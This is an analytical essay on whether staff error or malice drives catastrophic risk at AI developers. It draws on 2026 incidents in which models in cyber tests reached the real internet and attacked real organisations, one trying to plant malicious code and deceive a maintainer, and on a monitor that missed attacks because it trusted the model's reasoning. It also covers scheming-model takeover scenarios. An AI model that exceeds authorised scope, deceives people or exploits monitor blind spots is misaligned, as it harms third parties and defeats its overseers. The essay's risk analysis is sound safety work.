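Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, ideally in a different account. A delay before permanent deletion also helps. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletion requests from software. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of finding the loss, so 48 hours would have been ample. But a 48-hour delay can expire over a weekend. If an agent deletes something at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed.

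A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. In the September case, it would have listed 55,550 files for deletion when the old mirror contained only 7,332, and a developer who knew roughly how big the mirror was would have noticed. The list must show each file's real location, because a script that follows a junction can report a live file under the mirror's folder name, so every line might have looked correct. A better script would also not follow junctions, and would stop if the number of files exceeded a limit set by the user.

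Written instructions to the agent are the weakest safeguard. They failed at Replit and at PocketOS, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". Instructions are still worth having because they are easy to write and probably prevent some errors, but a company should not count them as a barrier when estimating how much damage an agent could do.

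## Test environments wrongly connected to the internet

In 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during security tests. In most cases, the testers believed the models had no internet connection. These incidents are the closest available evidence of what can happen when people make ordinary mistakes with a powerful unreleased model.

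### The environment that Anthropic believed was sealed

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. A tester hides a piece of information, the flag, on a computer in a made-up company's network, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic ran some of these exercises in environments that belonged to Irregular, a start-up that top AI developers trust to evaluate their models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

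According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that ship with its public models to measure what the underlying model could do. The models still had their safety training, unlike helpful-only versions. Anthropic writes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

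The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model gained access to real systems. Four affected the same organisation, and the other two affected one each. In the most serious case, the model got into a live database with several hundred rows.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified the three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

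In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent overlooked a batch of runs that also turned out to have internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in that batch. It dated from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

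### The checks that nobody ran

Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before the exercises, watching the logs during them, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the evaluations ended.

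Sampling works poorly for rare events. If reviewers examine a random fraction *f* of all transcripts, the chance that they include at least one of the six bad runs is

1 − (1 − *f*)^6.

A 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including an incident, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Reviewers would have needed to examine about 40% of the transcripts for a 95% chance, and would still have had to recognise the incident when they read it.

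The problem was also hard to detect. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything the model is supposed to do. The problem arose in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models.

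This is a good explanation for missing the attacks, but not for missing the open connection. Anyone could have checked for one before the model started by trying to load a public web page from each machine. The check would have taken minutes and would not have required telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

### What the two companies misunderstood

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which suggests that the companies had different ideas about the set-up. But it also says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, which suggests that both had the same wrong idea.

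Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and that it plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers. This does not settle why the environment was connected. Perhaps Irregular had designed it to allow a connection for some tests and nobody confirmed that the connection was off for Anthropic's, but neither company has said so.

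A second error made one of the exercises worse. The name Irregular invented for the fictional company matched a little-known real domain. Irregular typically checks invented names against real companies and websites, but the check missed this match, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". The instructions gave the model the simulated company's internal addresses, but in a handful of runs it targeted the real domain instead. Even a careful check can go out of date, because someone may register the name afterwards.

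Irregular says the whole issue originated in a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario and only one involved a shared name. An open internet connection can explain all three, including the two without a shared name.

### One testing company, four developers

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been affected too. OpenAI (2026) describes nearly the same error. The environment had internet access, contrary to the prompt, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI's disclosure of one incident had therefore led Anthropic to find a fault that had also caused another incident at OpenAI.

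In early August, Meta also disclosed an incident, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently" gave one of Meta's models internet access, according to a statement quoted by CTV News. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that, when asked whether the problem had affected any other customers, an Irregular spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not give further details.

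In September, Google, another Irregular customer, confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies during a test by Irregular in May (Sabin, 2026; Kerns, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these cases, notes that Google had known about the break-ins since July and disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. The model's behaviour is reassuring, but it does not excuse the open connection, and other customers of the same tester had an interest in knowing about that connection.

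The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent failures by models. The Google, Meta and OpenAI cases support that description. Irregular's engineers were insiders at all four developers in the sense that they had authorised access to models with reduced safeguards. A developer could therefore have had this incident even if it had vetted all its own employees perfectly.

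### Intended internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, connected its models to the internet on purpose so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026, after turning off the developers' cyber classifiers.

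OpenAI says the prompt identified the simulated networks that the models could attack and named several systems that they could not. But AISI never told the models what they could do on the open internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions there, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

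AISI identifies several human errors. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, although it also misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the exercise. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

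Willison was surprised that AISI had combined unrestricted internet access with disabled classifiers, and found the result "entirely unsurprising", a judgment that is somewhat easier to make in hindsight. AISI points out that such configurations were common in the field, and that its sandbox kept the models away from its internal systems.

AISI also found its problem much faster. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The errors in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months. Monitoring outgoing traffic was more useful than assuming there was none, even though the monitoring was not designed for this purpose.

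Bad runs were also far more common at AISI (one in 12) than at Anthropic (one in 23,500). AISI counted less serious acts, and its task was hard and sometimes looked impossible. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, which may include many where the connection was closed. Anthropic's low rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an employee left another environment open, particularly if the model was stuck on its task.

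### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the models in Irregular's tests, they started without an open internet connection. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

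About two months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, an internal team saw models using the internet without permission and communicating in an unintended way. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged the same kind of communication. On-call staff traced it to the models and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

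Axios does not report whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen. If they did not, each group may have thought it was looking at an isolated oddity. The decision to continue is harder to defend if they knew. Either way, the monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people responded wrongly to its alert.

This kind of monitoring seems to have been incomplete. A later investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits on its sites. Willison dates the first edit to about 12 May. He also quotes an OpenAI executive who said in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if models use the internet without permission. Staff presumably could not do this reliably before.

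### What kinds of error these were

The table applies Reason's classes to each case. The rows for Irregular cover the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

| Case | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | The environment had an open connection that nobody tested for | Latent condition |
| Irregular | Staff told the models there was no internet access because they believed it | Mistake |
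| Irregular | The name check missed a real domain | Probably a mistake |
| AISI | Staff relied on a risk judgement made for weaker models | Mistake |
| AISI | The prompt set no limits on the use of the internet | Latent condition |
| AISI | Some prompts made the task look impossible | Slip or mistake |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Mistake |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An earlier observation did not lead to an effective response | Lapse or latent condition |

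Some entries are uncertain because the organisations have published little about what individuals did. Someone at Irregular may have selected the wrong network setting by accident, which would be a slip, or misunderstood the test and selected the setting they intended, which would be a mistake. The error in the name check was a mistake if the engineer searched properly but drew the wrong conclusion, and a lapse if the engineer forgot part of the check.

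None of the accounts describes a violation, but some of the errors may still be negligent rather than accidental. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert, and AISI knew it had given the models an open connection. Those two cases are closer to negligence than Anthropic's, where the staff had no particular reason to doubt what they believed, although they did have a reason to check it because they had removed the other safeguards themselves.

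### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this view, the models' behaviour was arguably reasonable because people had told them to attack a target and had wrongly said that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

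By 31 August, the company had changed its position and described both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: reasoning that distorted the evidence to suit the task, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. On 9 September, it withdrew part of its July argument, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs.

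The main evidence came from rerunning the models from points partway through the original transcripts, with changes to what they saw. The results differed by model:

- Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
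- The internal research model, which had stopped in the original run, carried on in most of the reruns. Its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

These results make the July account hard to defend for Mythos 5. The operational explanation is more plausible for Opus 4.7, since a clear statement of what was off limits might well have prevented the attack.

Irregular still favours an operational explanation. It argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model, because the site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. But the dispute is about what a model does when it has the opportunity, not whether it is able to break in.

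AISI's figures also suggest differences between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, because some models found and reused accounts that an earlier model had left behind. This may exaggerate the gap, but the set-up alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

Newer models behave better in simulations. When Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why its successors behave better. The successors may be better trained, or they may be better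 at noticing tests. If they are noticing tests, the 30% figure could be too low for a real environment connected to the internet by mistake.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI case. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, which focuses on the models rather than on decisions by OpenAI's employees.

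In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). AISI said it also intended to commission a review from METR.

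*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR document from 20 October, assesses part of Anthropic's August risk report and relies solely on that report. It is separate from the investigation of the incidents, though the two are easily confused. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

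The two explanations are compatible because most of the harm depended on both causes. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A model that reliably stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would also have done much less damage. The alignment problem has a human element too, since Anthropic now regards leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 as a mistake.

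The operational failure is enough to judge the trusted-insider argument, because well-meaning people at several organisations made errors that vetting would not have prevented, and their models did harm as a result. The alignment findings matter for estimating how much harm the next such error will do.

### Why a small error had large effects

An unwanted internet connection on a test machine is a common and usually harmless fault, because ordinary software does not search for systems to attack. In these tests, however, the testers had instructed a capable model to attack a company and keep trying until it succeeded, and the open connection gave it access to real targets. The assigned goal worked much like a person's intent to cause harm, which defenders of the trusted-insider argument assume is necessary for serious harm to occur.

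The network setting was also the main safeguard, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers were off. Anthropic later ran its current classifiers on the first three incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the model's steps in each. A single flag is enough to end a session. However, leaving the classifiers on would also have blocked permitted parts of the exercise. Anthropic admitted in August that without them it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

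The false belief that the environments were sealed also weakened other defences. Staff who think an environment is sealed have little reason to watch its traffic. Staff also told the models in the prompt that there was no connection, which gave the models a ready explanation for any sign that a target was real. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits on internet access as instructions, which still apply if a setting is wrong.

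The same belief could have misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The network barrier, the model's caution and the monitor were therefore not independent defences.

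The models worked for long periods without human intervention. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague, but these models had no one to ask, and nobody was reading their output as they worked.

Break-ins were rare, but there were enough exercises to make at least one likely. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 exercises, a developer that ran 1,000 exercises would have about a 4% chance of at least one break-in, if the exercises were independent. With 100,000 exercises, the chance would be about 99%.

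## Whether error or malice dominates catastrophic harm

The models that broke into real companies during the 2026 tests did little known damage. A defender of the trusted-insider argument can therefore accept that careless staff cause most incidents but argue that their errors cause only minor harm, and that a catastrophe requires someone who intends to cause it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "dominant", which can mean that error causes the most incidents, the most total cost, or the most extreme losses. Ponemon's counts support the first claim and, less firmly, the second. The third claim is the relevant one for catastrophes, but it does not follow from the other two, because frequent incidents can be mild.

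### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company has 14 negligent and 5 malicious incidents a year, and each costs at least some minimum amount. The chance that an incident costs more than *r* times the minimum is 1/*r*² if it is negligent and 1/*r* if it is malicious. One negligent incident in 100 then costs more than ten times the minimum, compared with one malicious incident in ten.

The expected number of losses above *r* each year is 14/*r*² for error and 5/*r* for malice. The two are equal when *r* is 2.8, and malice has the higher number when *r* is larger. The last two columns of the table swap the two tails, so error has the heavier one.

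| Loss exceeds the minimum by a factor of | Errors per year | Malicious incidents per year | Errors per year, tails swapped | Malicious incidents per year, tails swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.0005 |

With the original tails, malice causes a loss of more than 100 times the minimum about once in 20 years and error about once in 714 years, so malice causes losses of that size about 36 times as often. With the tails swapped, error causes losses of every size more often than malice does, and 280 times as often at 100 times the minimum.

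Error can have the higher total cost even when malice causes most of the extreme losses. If no incident can cost more than 50 times the minimum, the average error costs 1.98 times the minimum and the average malicious incident 4.91 times. The yearly totals are then 27.7 times the minimum for error and 24.6 for malice. Error causes more incidents and costs more in total, but malice causes about nine times as many losses above 25 times the minimum. If the limit were 1,000 times the minimum, malice would also cost more in total, by 39.5 to 28.0, even though ordinary incidents would be unchanged.

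Vetting changes the result less than one might expect. If it prevented nine in ten malicious incidents, the crossover would move from 2.8 to 28 times the minimum, but malice would still cause 3.6 times as many losses above 100 times the minimum. In general, if the two chances fall as 1/*r*^*a* for error and 1/*r*^*b* for malice, the ratio of errors to malicious incidents above *r* is

2.8 × *r*^(*b* − *a*).

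The incident counts provide only the 2.8 figure. The difference between the exponents matters far more for very large losses, and nobody has measured it for AI developers.

### Measured tails

Real losses can be at least as heavy-tailed as the invented ones. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects published tail exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking business, and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. When the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past losses keeps jumping as larger ones occur. Past totals are therefore a poor guide to whether error or malice will cost more.

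Data breaches follow a similar pattern. According to *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), one in ten breaches of more than 10,000 records exceeds a million. That implies an exponent of about 0.5, since 100^(−0.5) is 0.1.

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest separated negligent from malicious breaches in a set of 2,253 US breaches made public between 2005 and 2015. Negligent breaches were nearly twice as frequent as malicious ones. The largest breach was the malicious theft of 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland. But breach sizes were heavy-tailed for both kinds, and the distribution that best fitted negligent breaches allowed for an extra skew towards large ones.

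*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026), citing the same research, also gives different median sizes for the two kinds of breach, 383 records for negligent ones and 3,141 for malicious ones. Malicious breaches were half as common overall, but if both kinds had an exponent of 0.5, this eightfold difference in size would make malicious breaches about 1.4 times as common as negligent ones among the very largest. This is only weak evidence about insiders, because the malicious group includes outside hackers.

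### Why intent could produce the worst losses

An employee who accidentally makes a storage folder public exposes whatever is in it. If one folder in a thousand holds model weights and errors affect folders at random, only one such error in a thousand exposes weights, whereas a thief would look specifically for the folder that holds them.

A malicious insider can learn what the logs record and avoid it, and he can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who has made an error normally stops when she notices it, and her colleagues help her fix it.

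This reasoning is sound for a person who wants a catastrophe, but few malicious insiders do. Most want money, a better job or revenge on an employer. A thief who plans to sell a model's weights has a reason to stop them from spreading. The extreme losses depend on the few people who would aim for the worst outcome, so the number of malicious incidents at ordinary companies is a poor measure of how many such people there are.

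### Why error could produce them

Errors need no motive and are far more common than malicious acts, so even a tiny share that became catastrophic would add up.

Errors normally stay small because nobody is trying to make them bigger. A capable model can make an error bigger without anyone intending harm, as happened in the 2026 tests.

More capable models can make an insider's mistakes more harmful, but they also help malicious insiders, so greater capability does not necessarily make error the larger danger. However, refusal training and monitoring mainly target requests that look harmful. They may miss a mistaken request that looks like ordinary work, such as an engineer asking an agent to "clean up" the wrong system. If models increase the harm from error faster than the harm from malice, records from before such models existed will understate the danger from error.

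### Bank losses

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new software that an engineer had failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight lost more than $460 million, and staff had received 97 automated emails about a related error before trading began but had not acted on them.

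Barings, a British bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million (about $1.3 billion at the time) on unauthorised trades. He had hidden his losses in a secret account for more than two years. Leeson said he first used the account to cover up a colleague's mistake.

Barings lost nearly three times as much as Knight, before adjusting for inflation. But it took Leeson years of deception to lose that much, while Knight's software lost about $10 million a minute with nobody directing it. Both malice and error can therefore cause extreme losses, but two cases are too few to tell which does so more often.

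A database of Italian bank losses is a better basis for comparison. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) analyses 145,473 losses of at least €5,000 from 33 banking groups between 2003 and 2013. Errors in executing transactions and managing processes accounted for 23.3% of the money lost, and internal fraud for 13.1%. Another 43.8% came from a category called clients, products and business practices, which ranges from careless advice to market manipulation. Malice could account for more of the total than error, depending on how much of the harm in that category was deliberate.

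For extreme losses, the estimated exponents were about 1.4 for execution errors and 1.6 for internal fraud. These point estimates give errors a slightly heavier tail, but the study used weekly totals, and its 95% confidence intervals were consistent with equal exponents. If the exponents are equal, neither cause becomes more common relative to the other as losses get larger.

A single case can determine the result in a smaller sample. *Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) examines one international bank, where the largest of 746 execution errors was 55 times the average and the largest of 423 external frauds was 309 times the average. That fraud was Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which cost the bank 37 times as much as the next largest, and without it external fraud would look far less extreme.

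Banks deal with this shortage of data on large losses partly by using hypothetical scenarios. The Bank for International Settlements' *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* found that many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios with losses above €10 million as actual losses of that size. An AI developer would have to rely on scenarios even more, since it has no comparable record of losses.

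### Airline deaths

Investigators examine nearly every fatal airline crash, so the record is more complete. Insurance Journal (2022), using data compiled by Bloomberg, reports that 554 people have died since 2013 in four crashes that pilots caused deliberately or probably deliberately. Another 1,745 people died on Western-built jets between 2012 and 2021 because of pilot error, mechanical failure or other causes. Excluding the most recent of the four crashes, which happened in March 2022, the other three killed 422 people, or 19% of the combined total for that decade. Their share would be larger if the comparison included only deaths from pilot error.

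Pilot suicides also accounted for a larger share of deaths as flying became safer. Total deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001–2010 to 1,858 in the following decade, as equipment and training improved, while deaths from pilot suicides rose. In two of the four crashes, the pilot kept a colleague out of the cockpit using strong locks that airlines had installed to stop hijackers.

This is the best evidence that intent matters more once an industry controls its errors, but it offers less support for vetting. After a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, a panel advising US regulators found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. AI developers have had far less time than airlines to reduce errors, so the airlines' current mix of causes may not apply to them.

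Aircraft size limits the death toll from most crashes, whatever the cause. An error caused the deadliest aviation accident, in Tenerife in 1977, when a captain started his take-off without clearance and hit another jumbo jet, killing 583 people. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people because they flew aircraft into occupied buildings. They were outsiders, and Bloomberg's count excludes terrorism, but the attack shows that choosing a target can raise the death toll above that limit.

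Deliberate crashes are so rare that one investigation can change how error and malice compare. Flight data that US investigators released in May 2026 indicate that both fuel switches on the China Eastern jet that crashed in March 2022 moved to off together, according to ThePrint's *US report says fuel supply was switched off* (2026). This supports the suspicion of a deliberate act.

The cause of the 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, is still unresolved. The preliminary report found that the fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" but assigned no blame (Fortune, *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash*, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) says investigators increasingly suspect deliberate action by a pilot. The UK Department for Transport's *Air India Flight AI-171 anniversary statement* (2026) confirms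 that the final report had not appeared by 12 June.

AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost* counts more than 2,500 deaths in commercial crashes from 2014 to 2025. If investigators confirm that the Air India crash was deliberate, 800 of those deaths, or about 32%, would be deliberate. Without that crash, the share would be about 22%. Even if investigators classified all four earlier crashes correctly, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten deliberate crashes in a period of the same length.

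### Pathogens

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with approved access had sent them, although a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. Some of the letters advised taking penicillin, so the sender may not have wanted many deaths.

An error with the same bacterium killed far more people, at least 66, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. In Reason's terms, failing to record it was probably a lapse. But the plant held so much anthrax because the government wanted a weapon, so the deaths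 resulted from intent as well as error.

The worst case may be the 1977 influenza, in which an H1N1 strain that had disappeared in 1957 spread around the world. Its genes almost matched those of strains from about 1950, though a virus circulating among people for 25 years should have changed. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the likeliest source was a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental laboratory release as established.

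*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* is more cautious and says nobody has confirmed these theories. The genetic evidence makes a natural origin hard to believe, but it does not show who made an error or where. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but a strain that spread worldwide almost certainly killed many more people than Sverdlovsk and the letters combined.

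A similar error in 2005 caused no reported outbreak. A supplier of test samples accidentally sent laboratories in 18 countries H2N2 influenza, a virus to which nobody born since 1968 had natural immunity. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

In these examples, error therefore did clearly more harm than malice, probably because a contagious virus spreads without further help. Whoever released the 1977 strain needed no plan, skill or persistence for it to reach other continents. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the harm at Sverdlovsk.

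A few examples still can't establish a rate. If error caused all three of the worst disasters in some field, it could still cause as few as 37% of such disasters in the long run, because at that rate the chance of three out of three is about 5% (0.37³). Even that calculation assumes that nobody chose the cases because error had caused them. The pathogen record disproves the claim that extreme harm requires intent, but it doesn't show that error usually causes such harm.

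### Estimates for AI

No expert survey or forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to divide catastrophic risk at frontier developers between insider error and insider malice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments added no new protections. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

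The experts gave an average of 21.0% for deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The second category covers misuse, misaligned models and accidents, so it isn't an estimate for error alone. The two categories also overlap, and their confidence intervals extend several points in each direction.

Experts disagree even more about models escaping human control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider this implausible within several years and others consider it likely.

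Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, rather than experts, what would most likely cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The answer was loss of control over AI in 88% of responses, competition between developers in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none. The 1% figure does not support a low estimate of the risk from staff error, because each model had to choose one cause and an organisation's error could lead to loss of control. The organisational category also combined accidental leaks with theft. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data.

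### Which AI catastrophes need intent

Without usable estimates, the best approach is to ask what each outcome requires. The table applies this to five possible catastrophes.

| Outcome | Must a person intend harm? | How staff error could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes the developer's control | No | Staff train a model with hidden goals and trust it with important work |
| A model damages critical infrastructure during a test or task | No | Someone connects it to the wrong system |
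| Someone builds a biological weapon with a model's help | Yes, usually an outsider | Staff leave filters off, leak a key or expose the weights |
| A hostile group steals the weights | Yes | Staff leave storage open or give an agent too much access |
| A few insiders use a model to seize power | Yes | Colleagues miss the warning signs |

Stix and colleagues describe versions of the first and last outcomes. In the first, a developer automates AI research with a model that, unknown to the developer, is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals of its own. The model gains access and resources as staff give it more work. Vetting employees does not address the main danger, because they can all be loyal and well-meaning. In the last, a company gains enough power from its internal models to threaten democracy. Vetting is more relevant there, although it may fail if those responsible for it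 are seeking power.

The argument that nobody steers an error towards catastrophe therefore fails for the first two outcomes, because the model can steer it, though how often it would is uncertain. The argument is largely correct for a deliberate seizure of power. Biological weapons and stolen weights are harder to classify because they may require both an error and a malicious act.

Suppose, with invented figures, that staff accidentally expose a model's weights once every ten years, and that an outsider has a 5% chance of finding and copying them before anyone closes the gap. That gives a 0.5% chance of theft per year. If the chance that an insider steals the weights is 0.2% per year, about 71% of thefts begin with an error, although all of them also involve malice. Halving the number of accidental exposures would cut thefts by 36%, compared with 14% for halving the risk from malicious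 insiders.

An incident report might reasonably list all these thefts as malicious, which would hide how many depended on an error. METR points out that withdrawing a model stops misuse by the public, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist.

The trusted-insider argument holds only if error contributes almost nothing to catastrophic risk, which is a much stronger claim than saying that malice contributes more than error. In the first invented example, error caused only about 3% of losses above 100 times the minimum, so a developer in that position could reasonably concentrate on malicious insiders. A developer whose models can act unattended for hours, or whose weights an outsider could copy after one wrong setting, has no good reason to assume that error's share of its catastrophic risk is so low.

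## Designing access and safeguards for error

Error is easier to design against than theft, because a person about to make a mistake would usually welcome being stopped, while a thief looks for gaps in the safeguards. For example, a launch screen that displays "PUBLIC SERVER" in large red letters could easily alert an engineer who has typed the wrong flag, but it would not stop someone stealing a model, who already knows where he is sending it. Background checks and the threat of dismissal do little to prevent mistakes like the engineer's.

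An employee needs a clear display, safe default settings, a way to undo an action, and an early warning if something goes wrong anyway.

An honest employee facing a deadline may try to get round a check that is in his way, so a check that people can't skip is more useful than a reminder. The design researcher Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), calls such checks forcing functions. A microwave oven has one that stops it from running with the door open. An AI developer could build a launch tool that won't start a test until it has confirmed that the test machine is offline.

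### Where the two aims agree and conflict

Some measures protect against both error and malice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving each user only the access their job requires, a principle they called least privilege. It is now a standard defence against spies and thieves, but they wrote that it primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They also recommended locks that need two keys, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open them.

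A second approver also helps guard against both malice and error, but the best person for each purpose may differ. A trusted colleague from the same team may be a good safeguard against malice if a thief could not recruit or deceive them, but a poor one against error if they share the first person's assumptions.

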